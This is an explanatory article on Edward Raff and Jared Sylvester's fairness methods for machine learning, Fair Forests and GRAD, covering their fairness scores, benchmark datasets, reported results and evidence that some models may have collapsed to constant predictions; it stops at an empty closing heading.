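# Edward Raff and Jared Sylvester's work on algorithmic fairness in machine learning

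## The papers, the fairness measures and the test data

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how to keep machine learning models from treating people differently because of characteristics such as age, gender or race. Researchers call a characteristic a protected attribute when predictions should not depend on it. These models are mostly classifiers, programs that learn from past cases to sort new ones into categories, such as good and bad credit risks. Edward Raff and Jared Sylvester studied the problem at Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm; Raff was also affiliated with the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Between December 2017 and December 2020 they released two methods for building fairer classifiers and two versions of an argument that such methods should be easy to use.

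*Fair Forests* (Raff, Sylvester and Mills, 2018), which presented their first method, appeared as a preprint in December 2017. It changed the rule by which decision trees choose their splits. Steven Mills also worked at Booz Allen. The paper was listed among the talks at a February 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society (AIES, *Accepted Papers*, 2018). Two workshop papers followed in Stockholm that summer. At the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *What About Applied Fairness?* (Sylvester and Raff, 2018) argued that some fairness is better than none. For FAT/ML, a July workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency, they wrote *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination* (2018), or GRAD, which trains a neural network to hide the protected attribute. They presented GRAD again on 3 October at DSAA, a data science conference in Turin, under a longer title ending in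 "A Fair Neural Network Learning Approach" (IEEE DSAA, *Program at a glance*, 2018). In December 2020, "Trimming the Thorns of AI Fairness Research" expanded the argument of *What About Applied Fairness?* in the IEEE Computer Society's *Bulletin of the Technical Committee on Data Engineering* (2020). Sylvester signed that version as an independent author.

### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

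Deleting the gender column before training tends to fail as a way to stop a model from using gender, because the remaining columns carry much of the same information. Researchers call this approach "fairness through unawareness". Adult, a census dataset used in all the experiments below, has a column for family relationship whose values include "husband" and "wife". A model trained without the gender column can split the data on "husband" and get a group that is almost entirely men. Occupation and hours of work are weaker clues, but a model can combine them. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training keeps whatever lowers the error.

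Raff and colleagues describe the deleted attribute as still present as a latent variable, which no column records but the other columns jointly reveal. Under their definition of fairness, which depends on this point, a model is fair if changing the protected attribute doesn't change its prediction. Taken literally, a model without a gender column passes immediately, because there is nothing to change. It can still give men and women very different predictions on average, and their main fairness score measures that gap.

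Zemel, Wu and colleagues had already tested for the leak directly in *Learning Fair Representations* (2013). They removed the protected attribute from three datasets and trained a simple linear predictor to recover it from the remaining columns. They then repeated the test on a version of the data that their own method had scrubbed. The raw columns revealed the attribute in all three datasets, and scrubbing moved the predictor's accuracy well down towards 0.5, the score they assigned to random guessing.

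Women make up 32.7% of the people in Adult, according to *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), so always guessing "man" is right about two-thirds of the time even without a leak. Recovery on Adult is therefore evidence of a leak only to the extent that it exceeds that level, rather than 0.5.

### Three scores

Raff and Sylvester also adopted Zemel and colleagues' scoring system. Let $y_i$ be the true label of person $i$, either 0 or 1, and let $\hat{y}_i$ be the model's prediction, a number from 0 to 1. Accuracy is 1 minus the average absolute difference between $y_i$ and $\hat{y}_i$. When every prediction is either 0 or 1, this equals the fraction of correct predictions.

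The group measure compares the average prediction for two groups, $A$ and $B$, such as women and men:

$$\text{Discrimination} = \left| \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} \hat{y}_i - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \hat{y}_i \right|$$

The individual measure looks at the $k$ people most similar to person $i$, the "nearest neighbours" of that person's record. Let $m_i$ be the sum of the neighbours' predictions divided by $k$, in other words their average. For $N$ people, the measure is the typical distance between a person's own prediction and that average:

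$$\text{Inconsistency} = \frac{|\hat{y}_1 - m_1| + |\hat{y}_2 - m_2| + \dots + |\hat{y}_N - m_N|}{N}$$

For both, 0 is the best possible score. The third score combines accuracy with group fairness:

$$\text{Delta} = \text{Accuracy} - \text{Discrimination}$$

The 2013 paper and GRAD both report Consistency, which is 1 minus Inconsistency. The formula printed in the 2013 paper mistakenly divides by $k$ outside the absolute value. With five neighbours, a model that predicted 1 for everybody would then get a Consistency of 0.2, although all its predictions agree. The version above follows *Fair Forests*, which correctly divides by $k$ inside the average $m_i$.

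A small example shows how the scores can diverge. Suppose four women and four men apply to a bank for loans. They form four pairs, each made up of a woman and a man with nearly identical records, so each is the other's single nearest neighbour ($k = 1$). A prediction of 1 means "grant the loan".

| Pair | Prediction for the woman | Prediction for the man |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 |
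| Third | 0 | 1 |
| Fourth | 1 | 0 |

The women's average is 0.50 and the men's is 0.75, so Discrimination is 0.25. Six of the eight people get a different prediction than their nearest neighbour does, so Inconsistency is 0.75. The two measures differ because of the fourth pair, where favouring a woman over a similar man cancels part of the gap between the groups but adds to the unequal treatment of individuals. If six of the eight predictions are correct, accuracy is 0.75 and Delta is 0.50.

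Reversing all eight true labels lowers accuracy to 0.25 and Delta to 0 but leaves Discrimination and Inconsistency unchanged, because, as Raff and colleagues note, the true label $y_i$ does not occur in either of their formulas. The two fairness scores depend only on how a model distributes its answers, not on whether they are correct.

In Adult, about 11% of women have an income above $50,000, and combining that with the overall rate gives roughly 31% for men. A flawless predictor would therefore have a Discrimination of about 0.20 and a Delta of about 0.80. A model that wrongly predicted high incomes for a fifth of all women, but was right about everyone else, would have zero Discrimination and a higher Delta, about 0.93. Whether that is an improvement depends on why the incomes differ and what the prediction is for, which the formula doesn't take into account.

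Zemel and colleagues knew that equal averages can hide bad treatment. In their example, an employer interviews the right proportion of a protected group but deliberately picks unqualified members, expecting them to fail. Inconsistency is meant to catch some of this, but deciding who counts as similar is difficult. It measures similarity by the distance between records, so it depends on what the columns contain. Any classifier that separates people will also usually put some near neighbours on opposite sides of its boundary, which raises its Inconsistency even if the boundary is in the right place.

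### The 2013 protocol

The scores came with a procedure for choosing and comparing models. The method in the 2013 paper, Learned Fair Representations (LFR), replaces each person's record with a set of probabilities, one for each of several "prototype" people. Training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

$$L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y$$

The first penalty, $L_z$, grows when the two groups map to the prototypes in different proportions. $L_x$ measures how much of the original record the prototypes lose, and $L_y$ measures errors in predicting the label. The weights are hyper-parameters, which the user must choose before training. Zemel and colleagues fixed $A_x$ at 0.01 and searched over five values for $A_y$ and six for $A_z$, or thirty combinations for each dataset.

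They chose among the candidate models by scoring each one on validation data, which they had kept out of training. They chose once for the lowest Discrimination and once for the highest Delta, then reported results on separate test data. They put ordinary logistic regression and two earlier fairness methods through the same process. One was a version of naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, that relabels some training examples to even out the groups. The other was logistic regression with an added penalty for prejudice.

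Raff and colleagues reused the measures and datasets, and compared their trees with the published results for the models that had the highest Delta. Delta gives accuracy and Discrimination equal weight and leaves out Inconsistency, so these baselines were not selected for individual fairness. Raff and colleagues scored their trees on a dataset's test set if it had one. Otherwise they used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and scores each part with a model trained on the other nine.

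### The three datasets

German Credit is the smallest dataset. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) describes 1,000 people by 20 features and classifies each as a good or bad credit risk. The protected attribute is age, which *Fair Forests* splits into two groups at 25. A corrected release, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), dates the loans to 1973–1975 and reports severe errors in the coding information of the widely used version. The data contain 700 good credits and 300 bad ones, but bad credits were heavily oversampled, so the bank's real customers defaulted much less often than these figures suggest.

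The Adult dataset comes from the March 1994 Current Population Survey in the United States, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker of the computer company Silicon Graphics prepared it. The task is to predict whether a person's income is above $50,000 from 14 features, and the protected attribute is gender. The full set has 48,842 records. Dropping those with unknown values leaves the 45,222 that Zemel and colleagues and Raff and colleagues used. The *UCI census codebook* splits these into 30,162 for training and 15,060 for testing.

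Heritage Health is by far the largest dataset. It comes from the Heritage Health Prize, a competition to predict how many days patients would spend in hospital in a given year. Zemel and colleagues changed the task to predicting whether a patient would spend any days there, and made age the protected attribute, divided at 65. They counted 147,473 patients, while *Fair Forests* reports 147,471, described by 149 features. Neither paper explains the difference, which is too small to affect any result.

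All three datasets remain in use, and *Learning Representational Disparities* (2025) tests on them with the same protected attributes. However, the version of Heritage Health varies between papers. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* uses one with 184,308 records and divides age groups at 60, so its figures are not directly comparable with those from the 2013 and 2018 experiments.

### What a constant predictor scores

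A model that ignores its input and gives everyone the same answer gets the best possible score, 0, on both measures, even though it has learned nothing about anyone. Discrimination is 0 because the two group averages are identical, and Inconsistency is 0 because every prediction equals the average of its neighbours' predictions.

The accuracy of a model that gives everyone the same answer depends only on which answer it gives. If that answer is the more common label, accuracy equals the majority share, the fraction of cases with that label. Delta is then the same number, because the Discrimination subtracted from accuracy is zero. A constant prediction between the two labels is less accurate under the 2013 formula. For example, predicting 0.25 for everyone in Adult, roughly the true rate of high incomes, still gives a perfect zero on both fairness measures, but accuracy is only about 0.63.

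The majority share is therefore the bar that a fair classifier has to clear before its accuracy means much.

| Dataset | Commoner label | Majority share |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Good credit risk | 0.700 |
| Adult | Income of $50,000 or less | 0.752 overall, about 0.754 in the test part |
| Heritage Health | No days in hospital | about 0.85 (estimate) |

These baselines are high. On Adult, the flawless predictor's Delta is about 0.80, only about 0.05 above the constant predictor's.

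The evidence for the three figures varies in quality. The German share is a direct count. For Adult, the codebook gives 75.22% for all records without unknown values, but no separate figure for the test part. The 0.754 comes from *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination*, where models with a Discrimination of 0 and a Consistency of 1 have an accuracy of 0.7543. That accuracy would mean 11,360 correct answers out of 15,060, and it is close to the codebook's overall share.

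The Heritage Health figure is less well supported because it rests on model results alone. A model in *Fair Forests* with zeros on both fairness measures has an accuracy of 0.8474, and models in GRAD with the same fairness scores reach 0.8491. As a loose check, 19.6% of patients over 60 in the larger version of the data spent time in hospital, and younger patients did so less often, so the majority share is above 0.80.

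Inferring the share from a model's accuracy assumes that the model is constant, which perfect fairness scores do not strictly prove. If people fell into separate clusters, with everyone's nearest neighbours inside their own cluster, a model could give different clusters different answers and still have zero Inconsistency. With the right mix of groups in the clusters, Discrimination would also be zero. This is unlikely in data like these, but it means the Health estimate cannot also be used as independent proof that the models behind it were constant.

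## Fair Forests: penalizing tree splits that reveal the protected attribute

A decision tree sorts people using a sequence of questions about their features, such as whether they own a house or work more than 40 hours a week. Each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which gives a prediction. To make trees fairer, Raff and colleagues changed only how the training algorithm picks the questions.

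### How a tree picks a split

Training starts with all the cases in a single node. The algorithm tries out each feature as a way of splitting them and keeps the one that best separates the labels. CART, a standard tree-building algorithm, measures how mixed a node is by its Gini impurity. If a share $p_j$ of the cases in node $T$ have label $j$, then

$$I(T) = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2$$

A node where everyone has the same label has an impurity of 0, and an even mix of two labels has an impurity of 0.5. The gain of a split is the amount by which it lowers impurity, with each branch $T_i$ weighted by its size:

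$$G = I(T) - \sum_i \frac{|T_i|}{|T|}\, I(T_i)$$

The algorithm makes the split with the largest gain, then repeats the search inside each branch. It never revises an earlier split. Each leaf predicts the most common label among the training cases that reach it.

A small change in the training data can greatly change a single decision tree. A random forest reduces this instability by training many trees and combining their predictions. Each tree gets a random sample of the cases, and each split can use only a random subset of the features. Raff and colleagues built on forests partly because an earlier comparison on over a hundred datasets had found them among the best methods, even without tuning.

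### The fair gain

The new rule computes two gains for every candidate split, one for the label and one for the protected attribute, and subtracts:

$$G_{\text{fair}} = G_{\text{label}} - G_{\text{protected}}$$

Raff and colleagues first divide each impurity by its largest possible value, $1 - 1/k$ for $k$ categories, so that both impurities range from 0 to 1. The rule always weights the two gains equally, so it adds no hyper-parameter for the user to set.

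Suppose a node holds 100 people, half with each label and half of each gender, and the algorithm has two features to choose from.

| Feature | Labels in each branch | Women/men in each branch | Gain on label | Gain on gender | Fair gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40/10 and 10/40 | 45/5 and 5/45 | 0.36 | 0.64 | −0.28 |
| B | 35/15 and 15/35 | 27/23 and 23/27 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

The normalised impurity of the labels starts at 1. In both of A's branches it is $(1 - 0.8^2 - 0.2^2)/0.5 = 0.64$, which gives a gain of 0.36. The same calculation for gender gives a gain of 0.64, so A reveals more about gender than about the label. An ordinary tree would choose A, but the fair rule chooses B.

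If the tree stopped after this one split, A would classify 80 people correctly and B 70. But A would give the favourable prediction to 90% of one gender and 10% of the other, a Discrimination of 0.80, compared with 0.08 for B.

Some theory supports working one node at a time. *Local Statistical Parity for the Estimation of Fair Decision Trees* (2025) proves that if the protected attribute is independent of which branch people take at every split, it is also independent of the finished tree's predictions. The fair gain penalises departures from that condition but doesn't enforce it. Feature B still reveals a little about the protected attribute, and these small amounts can add up over many splits. Raff and colleagues also note that a revealing feature can still be chosen if every alternative is worse.

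"Fair Forests" doesn't explain what happens when every candidate split has a negative fair gain. A program that refuses such splits would turn the node into a leaf. If that happened at the first node, the tree would make the same prediction for every input.

### More than two groups

Normalised impurity works for any number of categories, but the Discrimination score compares only two groups. Raff and colleagues extend it to $k$ groups by comparing each group's average prediction $\mu_i$ with the overall average $\mu$:

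$$\text{Discrimination} = \frac{2}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} |\mu - \mu_i|$$

With two groups, the overall average lies between the two group averages, so their distances from it add up to the original gap. The score can understate the largest gap when there are more than two groups. For example, three groups of equal size with averages of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 get a score of 0.4, although the highest and lowest averages are 0.6 apart.

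For a numeric attribute such as age, they define Maximum Discrimination, or MaxD, as the largest Discrimination across all thresholds that split the population in two. MaxD can't be smaller than the Discrimination at a threshold chosen in advance, such as 25 years.

Numeric attributes also need their own gain. CART normally scores a numeric split by how much it reduces variance, but Raff and colleagues use the movement of the averages instead. With $\mu_T$ and $\sigma_T$ as the attribute's mean and standard deviation in the node, and $\mu_{T_i}$ as its mean in a branch, the quantity they describe is

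$$G_{\text{numeric}} = \frac{1}{3} \sum_i \frac{|T_i|}{|T|} \min\left(\frac{|\mu_T - \mu_{T_i}|}{\sigma_T},\, 3\right)$$

The printed formula is 1 minus this, which reverses its meaning. A split that leaves the average age the same in both branches would get the maximum penalty of 1, but according to the appendix it should get none. The same slip would make useless splits look best when the label is numeric. Dropping the "1 minus" fixes both problems.

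Even the corrected gain never exceeds 1/3, because the weighted mean distance between the branch averages and the overall average can't be more than one standard deviation. The gain on a two-category attribute can reach 1. In the example above, coding gender as a number would cut feature A's penalty from 0.64 to about 0.27.

Splits with equal averages can still lead to discrimination by Raff and colleagues' own MaxD score, although they argue that equal averages mean no discrimination. Suppose there are equal numbers of people aged 20, 50 and 80, and a split separates the 50-year-olds from everyone else. The average age is 50 in both branches, so there is no penalty. If the tree then approves only the 50-year-olds, the approval rate is 0% below a threshold of 35 and 50% above it, so MaxD is 0.5.

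### Results on the three datasets

Raff and colleagues did no tuning for any of their tree models. These are their results for forests, next to the majority share for each dataset:

| Dataset | Majority share | Forest | Accuracy | Discrimination | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.700 | Ordinary | 0.6970 | 0.0059 | 0.0020 |
| | | Fair | 0.7000 | 0 | 0 |
| Adult | 0.752 overall, 0.754 in test part | Ordinary | 0.8501 | 0.3038 | 0.3944 |
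| | | Fair | 0.7530 | 0 | 0 |
| Heritage Health | about 0.85 | Ordinary | 0.8472 | 0.0007 | 0.0005 |
| | | Fair | 0.8474 | 0 | 0 |

The Fair Forest had a better Delta than all the earlier methods on German Credit and Health. On Adult, its Delta of 0.7530 was second to the fair version of naive Bayes, which scored 0.7711. The naive Bayes model was more accurate, at 0.7847, and had a Discrimination of only 0.0136, but its Inconsistency was high, at 0.4366.

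The earlier methods were weak competition. Raff and colleagues took twelve results from the 2013 comparison, covering four methods on three datasets, and only the naive Bayes result on Adult was more accurate than always predicting the more common answer. Ordinary logistic regression, for example, had an accuracy of 0.6787 on Adult.

Even without the fair rule, using a forest instead of a single tree reduced Discrimination from 0.3563 to 0.3038 on Adult and from 0.0381 to 0.0059 on German Credit. Single trees with the fair rule did a little worse than Fair Forests. On Adult, the fair tree had an accuracy of 0.7511, with small but nonzero scores on both fairness measures.

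In another experiment, they protected age as a number instead of as two groups. This made no difference for forests, whose fairness scores were all already 0. For a single fair tree on German Credit, MaxD fell from 0.0216 to 0.0054, and Discrimination at the original threshold fell from 0.0082 to 0.0047. They conclude that protecting the full range of ages also gives better protection at the threshold of interest. The evidence is thin because accuracy fell from 0.6990 to 0.6960, a difference of three people, and both trees did slightly worse than a constant predictor. We also can't tell from this result which version of the numeric formula the code used, because the printed version penalises every split by at least 2/3, which could also lead to nearly constant trees.

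For regression, Raff and colleagues predicted the number of days in hospital from the Health data. The fair trees and forests had mean squared errors between 2.662 and 2.664, compared with 2.904 for the ordinary tree and 2.735 for the ordinary forest. Discrimination was tiny for every model, but Inconsistency fell from above 1 for the ordinary models to between 0.07 and 0.14 for the fair ones. The fair models' predictions still varied between people, but much less. They don't report the error from predicting the same average stay for everyone, so it's unclear how much the fair models had learned.

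### Did the forests learn anything?

On German Credit, the Fair Forest seems to make the same prediction for every applicant. Its accuracy equals the share of applicants in the majority class, and both of its fairness scores are 0. This is an inference from the published tables, since Raff and colleagues don't report the predictions.

To check that the method wasn't specific to age and gender, they protected every feature in turn, training a new forest each time. On German Credit and Health, Discrimination fell to 0 for every feature and accuracy never changed. They present this as a sign that the mechanism is general, but it also strengthens the suspicion that the forests all gave everyone the same answer, which would produce identical results. Forests that avoid different information would normally make somewhat different predictions and at least slightly different numbers of mistakes.

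The fair rule also had little to fix on these two datasets, because the ordinary forest's predictions were already almost constant, with an Inconsistency of 0.0020 on German Credit and 0.0005 on Health. This affects another claim, that the fair rule can improve accuracy. Accuracy did rise on both datasets, but only to the share of the majority class. On German Credit, the forest's improvement amounts to three people out of 1,000.

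One of the baselines may have the same problem. The 2013 LFR method scored 0 on both fairness measures on Health, with an accuracy of 0.7365. Giving every patient a 16% chance of a hospital stay would produce about the same results under the 2013 formula.

The Adult results are harder to interpret. When the protected attribute was gender, the Fair Forest again scored zero on both measures, and its accuracy of 0.7530 was within about 0.001 of the majority class's share of the data. It doesn't exactly match that share in either the full dataset or the test set, possibly because the data were split slightly differently. If the forest did predict the majority class for everyone, that would explain why accuracy fell from 0.8501.

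However, the rule doesn't always lead to a collapse. When Raff and colleagues protected each Adult feature in turn, accuracy averaged about 0.80, well above the majority share, so the forests could still predict income while protecting most features. Discrimination fell for every feature but reached 0 only for gender, which mattered most for the experiment and was where the apparent collapse occurred.

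The forests must also have made splits, because Raff and colleagues could measure how much each feature contributed to them. On German Credit, the most important feature changed from the status of the applicant's checking account to housing. The splits are weaker evidence against a collapse, since a tree can split without changing any predictions. If a node with 70% good credit risks splits into branches with 80% and 60%, both branches still predict "good".

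Family relationship remained the most important feature for Adult under the fair rule, which is puzzling because "husband" and "wife" reveal gender. Capital gains, capital losses and education lost most of their importance. Raff and colleagues suggest that these features were too closely correlated with gender, and that a company seeing this might decide to collect more data on women with investments. But Zhang and Ntoutsi (2019), in *FAHT*, report correlations with gender of only −0.05 for capital gains and capital losses and 0.00 for education, against 0.27 for relationship. These correlations can miss nonlinear patterns and mean little for categories coded as numbers, but they still cast doubt on the explanation and the advice about data collection based on it.

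### Were these the first fair trees?

In *Discrimination aware decision tree learning* (2010), Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy changed a decision tree's splitting criterion to reduce discrimination. One of their criteria subtracted the information gain on the protected attribute from the gain on the label. Raff and colleagues' later method was therefore not the first for building fair decision trees, although they describe it as the first to their knowledge.

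The 2010 rule uses entropy, another measure of how mixed a node is, where Fair Forests uses Gini impurity. Otherwise the two rules are the same when there are two labels and two groups, because normalisation then doubles both gains and can't change which split wins. Zahid, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *FairUDT*, also trace the subtraction in Fair Forests to the 2010 work. Kamiran is one of their co-authors and so has a stake in this attribution, but the formulas confirm it.

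Neither the Fair Forests preprint nor the AIES proceedings version, which repeats the claim to be first, cites the 2010 paper. Both cite a 2009 paper by Kamiran and Calders on altering the training data. The 2010 paper covered single trees and one protected attribute with two values, so it doesn't undermine the narrower claims about random forests and numeric protected attributes.

The earlier group had also found that subtraction did little by itself. In a 2013 overview of their methods, *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models*, Kamiran and colleagues report that an ordinary tree on Adult had a Discrimination of 0.167 and an accuracy of 0.860. They call it a "surprising failure" that changing only the splitting criterion did not significantly reduce the Discrimination.

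Relabelling leaves after training is what worked. For each leaf, they calculated how much Discrimination and accuracy would fall if its prediction were reversed. They then reversed the leaves that gave the largest drop in Discrimination relative to the accuracy lost, until the Discrimination was gone. On Adult this brought it down to 0 with what they describe as reasonably high accuracy. According to Zahid and colleagues, the criterion that worked best with relabelling was the *sum* of the two gains, the opposite of the Fair Forests rule.

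Zhang and Ntoutsi got a similar result when they put the 2010 criterion into their own kind of tree. Discrimination on Adult was 0.2261 with the criterion and 0.2259 without it. Oddly, nearly the same rule took Raff and colleagues from 0.3038 to exactly 0. The treatment of negative scores may explain the difference. A tree that always takes the best available split, even one with a negative score, will eventually use most of the information that reveals gender, whereas a tree that rejects such splits may never split at all. None of these papers tests this explanation, and the use of forests or Gini impurity might also matter.

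### Later splitting rules

Zhang and Ntoutsi designed FAHT for data that arrive in a continuous stream. Their rule measures the gap between men's and women's rates of favourable labels, before the split and within its branches, rather than how well the split predicts gender. It multiplies the reduction in this gap by the information gain, so a split that widens the gap gets a negative score. On Adult, Discrimination fell from 0.226 to 0.163 and accuracy from 0.839 to 0.818, a much milder trade-off than in Fair Forests. The formula has an odd jump, though, because a split that leaves the gap unchanged scores the full information gain, while one that shrinks it slightly scores that gain times a small number. The rule can therefore prefer a split that leaves the gap unchanged to one that slightly reduces it.

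Pereira Barata, Takes and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Tree Classifier using Strong Demographic Parity*, returned to subtraction but added a setting for the trade-off, $\Theta$, between 0 and 1. Their criterion, SCAFF, is

$$(1 - \Theta)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{label}} - \Theta\,\text{AUC}_{\text{protected}}$$

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person from one class scores higher than a randomly chosen person from the other, with ties counting as half. For the protected attribute, they use whichever direction gives the larger value, so 0.5 means neither group tends to score higher. AUC doesn't depend on where the user sets the cut-off between approval and rejection.

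AUC also exposes a constant predictor, which scores 0.5 on the label however common one answer is. With $\Theta$ at 0.7 and both race and gender protected on Adult, SCAFF kept the label AUC above 0.8 while lowering the AUC for both protected attributes to 0.55. Pereira Barata and colleagues compared SCAFF with FAHT's criterion and two of the 2010 criteria, using forests of 500 trees for each. SCAFF generally gave better combinations of performance and fairness, but it requires the extra setting that Raff and colleagues had wanted to avoid.

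A single fairness measure can also miss other kinds of unfairness. Bagriacik and Otero (2024), in *Multiple fairness criteria in decision tree learning*, rank each candidate feature on entropy and four fairness measures, including one based on similar individuals. They discard any feature that another matches or beats on every criterion, then choose among the rest. Across fourteen datasets, they report better fairness than C4.5, a standard tree algorithm, with no loss of accuracy.

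In FairUDT, Zahid and colleagues reverse the Fair Forests idea by looking for splits that bring out the differences between men's and women's outcomes, so that the leaves show where the training data are most unequal. They then relabel individual cases in the leaves where the gap exceeds a threshold, and train other models on the corrected data.

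## GRAD: training a neural network to hide the protected attribute

The Fair Forests rule can't be applied to a neural network, which has no splits. A neural network passes a person's record through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called features. If the features reveal a protected attribute such as gender, the predictions can depend on it. *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination* describes a way to train the network so that a second predictor can't work out the protected attribute from the features.

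### One trunk and two branches

A GRAD network has three parts. The trunk turns a record into features. One branch uses those features to predict the label, such as whether someone's income is above $50,000. The other uses them to predict the protected attribute and is needed only during training.

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. A loss measures how wrong the predictions are, and its gradient gives the change in the loss as each of the network's internal numbers, or parameters, increases. Every training step moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. GRAD has one loss for the label, $L_y$, and one for the attribute, $L_a$:

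$$L = L_y + \lambda L_a$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the method's only added hyper-parameter, and Raff and Sylvester set it to 100. With a step size of $\eta$, the label branch, the attribute branch and the trunk have these updates:

$$\theta_y \leftarrow \theta_y - \eta\,\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_y}$$

$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a - \eta\,\lambda\,\frac{\partial L_a}{\partial \theta_a}$$

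$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_a}{\partial \theta_f}\right)$$

Both branches learn in the ordinary way. The minus sign inside the last bracket is the gradient reversal. As the attribute branch gets better at predicting gender from the trunk's features, the reversal causes the trunk to keep changing those features so that gender is harder to predict.

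Suppose the label gradient for one trunk parameter is 0.5 and the attribute gradient is 0.02. At a weight of 100, they combine to $0.5 - 100 \times 0.02 = -1.5$. The label loss alone would have lowered this parameter, but the step raises it because the weighted attribute term is larger, even though the attribute gradient is 25 times smaller. The step would lower the parameter only if the attribute gradient fell below 0.005, which can happen once the features contain very little information about the attribute.

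GRAD avoids directly rewarding wrong predictions of the protected attribute, because its attribute branch is always trained to predict correctly. If the whole network were instead rewarded for wrong predictions, it could learn to label every woman a man and every man a woman. Such a network would still encode everyone's gender, and reversing its answers would recover it perfectly.

### Two variants and a rule for stopping

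Raff and Sylvester tested two versions. GRAD-Pred is the network described above. GRAD-Auto replaces the label branch with one that reconstructs the original record, which makes the network an autoencoder. Its features are meant to keep as much information as possible other than the protected attribute, so that someone else can later train a smaller model on them for any task.

Raff and Sylvester trained the network for many epochs, or passes over the data, and kept the version with the lowest Discrimination on validation data. They did not consider accuracy when choosing it, which matters for interpreting the results.

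### Results against earlier methods

Raff and Sylvester compared GRAD with three earlier methods for learning fair features. LFR is the 2013 method based on prototypes. The Variational Fair Autoencoder (VFAE) separates the protected attribute from the features and adds a penalty when the two groups' features have different distributions. Adversarially Learned Fair Representations (ALFR), by Harrison Edwards and Amos Storkey, also trains an opponent to predict the attribute, but the opponent is a separate network. Raff and Sylvester could not replicate the results for VFAE and ALFR, so the comparisons with those two methods are less reliable.

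GRAD had the best individual fairness throughout. According to April 2019 reading notes on *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination*, GRAD usually ranked first or second on the other scores, and neither of its two variants was clearly better. The notes also criticise the limited comparison with ALFR, the most similar earlier method.

These are the scores for LFR and GRAD-Pred on two of the datasets, next to what a constant predictor would get:

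| Dataset | Majority share | LFR accuracy | LFR Discrimination | GRAD-Pred accuracy | GRAD-Pred Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.700 | 0.591 | 0.004 | 0.675 | 0.001 |
| Adult | about 0.754 | 0.702 | 0.001 | 0.754 | 0.000 |

GRAD-Pred beats LFR by 5 percentage points on Adult and 8 on German Credit. But LFR was well below the majority share on both datasets, so a model could improve on it a lot by predicting the most common outcome for everyone. On German Credit, GRAD-Pred is still below the majority share.

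Methods can achieve nearly equal group averages with higher accuracy than this. *Ethical Adversaries* (Delobelle, Temple and colleagues, 2020) lists published results for Adult, including a naive Bayes method with an accuracy of 0.801 and a Discrimination of 0.001. The paper doesn't list that method's Inconsistency, so the method may treat similar individuals less evenly.

### Protecting one attribute can expose another

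Raff and Sylvester used a fourth dataset, Diabetes, to test what happens with two protected attributes. When GRAD-Pred protected only race, Discrimination by gender rose from 0.0458 to 0.0713. When it protected only gender, Discrimination by race rose from 0.0418 to 0.0785. Protecting both attributes lowered Discrimination by race and by gender.

One possible reason is that a network without clues related to race relies more on other columns, some of which are related to gender. However, GRAD-Auto showed the shift in only one direction. It's also unclear how the network handled two attributes at once, or whether the earlier methods would have benefited from the same treatment. Still, the result is a good reason to measure Discrimination for attributes that a model isn't trained to protect.

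### Did GRAD-Pred learn anything on Adult?

On Adult, GRAD-Pred scores the same as a constant predictor, with an accuracy of 0.7543 and 0 for both Discrimination and Inconsistency. The accuracy exactly matches the test set's majority share, but this is weak evidence that GRAD-Pred makes constant predictions, because the figure for the majority share was taken from that accuracy. The two perfect fairness scores are stronger evidence.

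GRAD-Pred therefore probably gave everyone the same answer, though this is an inference from the published scores. Three features of the method could have contributed.

The network can hide gender perfectly by giving everyone identical features. Adel, Valera and colleagues (2019) warn in *One-Network Adversarial Fairness* that the trunk in their own version of gradient reversal could do this by mapping every record to zero. The label branch is supposed to prevent this, but at a weight of 100 its influence on the trunk can be small. If the features do become constant, the label branch can do no better than predict the more common label every time.

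The rule for choosing an epoch makes this outcome more likely to be selected. A constant predictor has a Discrimination of 0, the lowest possible score. If the network became a constant predictor in even one epoch, the rule would pick that epoch or one tied with it, however accurate the others were.

A collapse would also explain why Raff and Sylvester report that their results were insensitive to the weight between 50 and 2,000. In the example above, the combined gradient is $-0.5$ at a weight of 50 and $-39.5$ at 2,000, so the fairness term dominates throughout that range. If a weight of 50 already produces a constant predictor, larger weights will produce the same scores.

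Elazar and Goldberg (2018) saw similar behaviour in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, where they used gradient reversal to hide the race of people writing tweets while classifying the tweets as positive or negative. At a weight of 5, accuracy on the main task was stuck at 50%, the level of random guessing. Above 5, training became extremely unstable. Weights aren't directly comparable between networks, since they depend on the sizes of the losses, but 100 is far outside the range that worked in their experiments.

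Delobelle and colleagues' own implementation of gradient reversal gives even clearer evidence on German Credit, with an accuracy of 0.710, no gap between the groups and an F1 score of 0.415. This F1 score combines precision and recall for each label, then averages the two labels equally. A model that always gives the more common answer, and is right 71% of the time, scores $2 \times 0.71 / 1.71 = 0.83$ on that label and 0 on the other, so its average is 0.415, the same as the reported figure.

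But a large weight doesn't always cause a collapse. On Diabetes, GRAD-Pred's predictions still differed by gender when it protected race, which is impossible for a constant predictor. Delobelle and colleagues' version didn't collapse on Adult either, although it did worse than a constant predictor, with an accuracy of 0.612 and a Discrimination of 0.059. It also reversed the gap, giving the favourable prediction to women almost twice as often as to men.

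### Before and after GRAD

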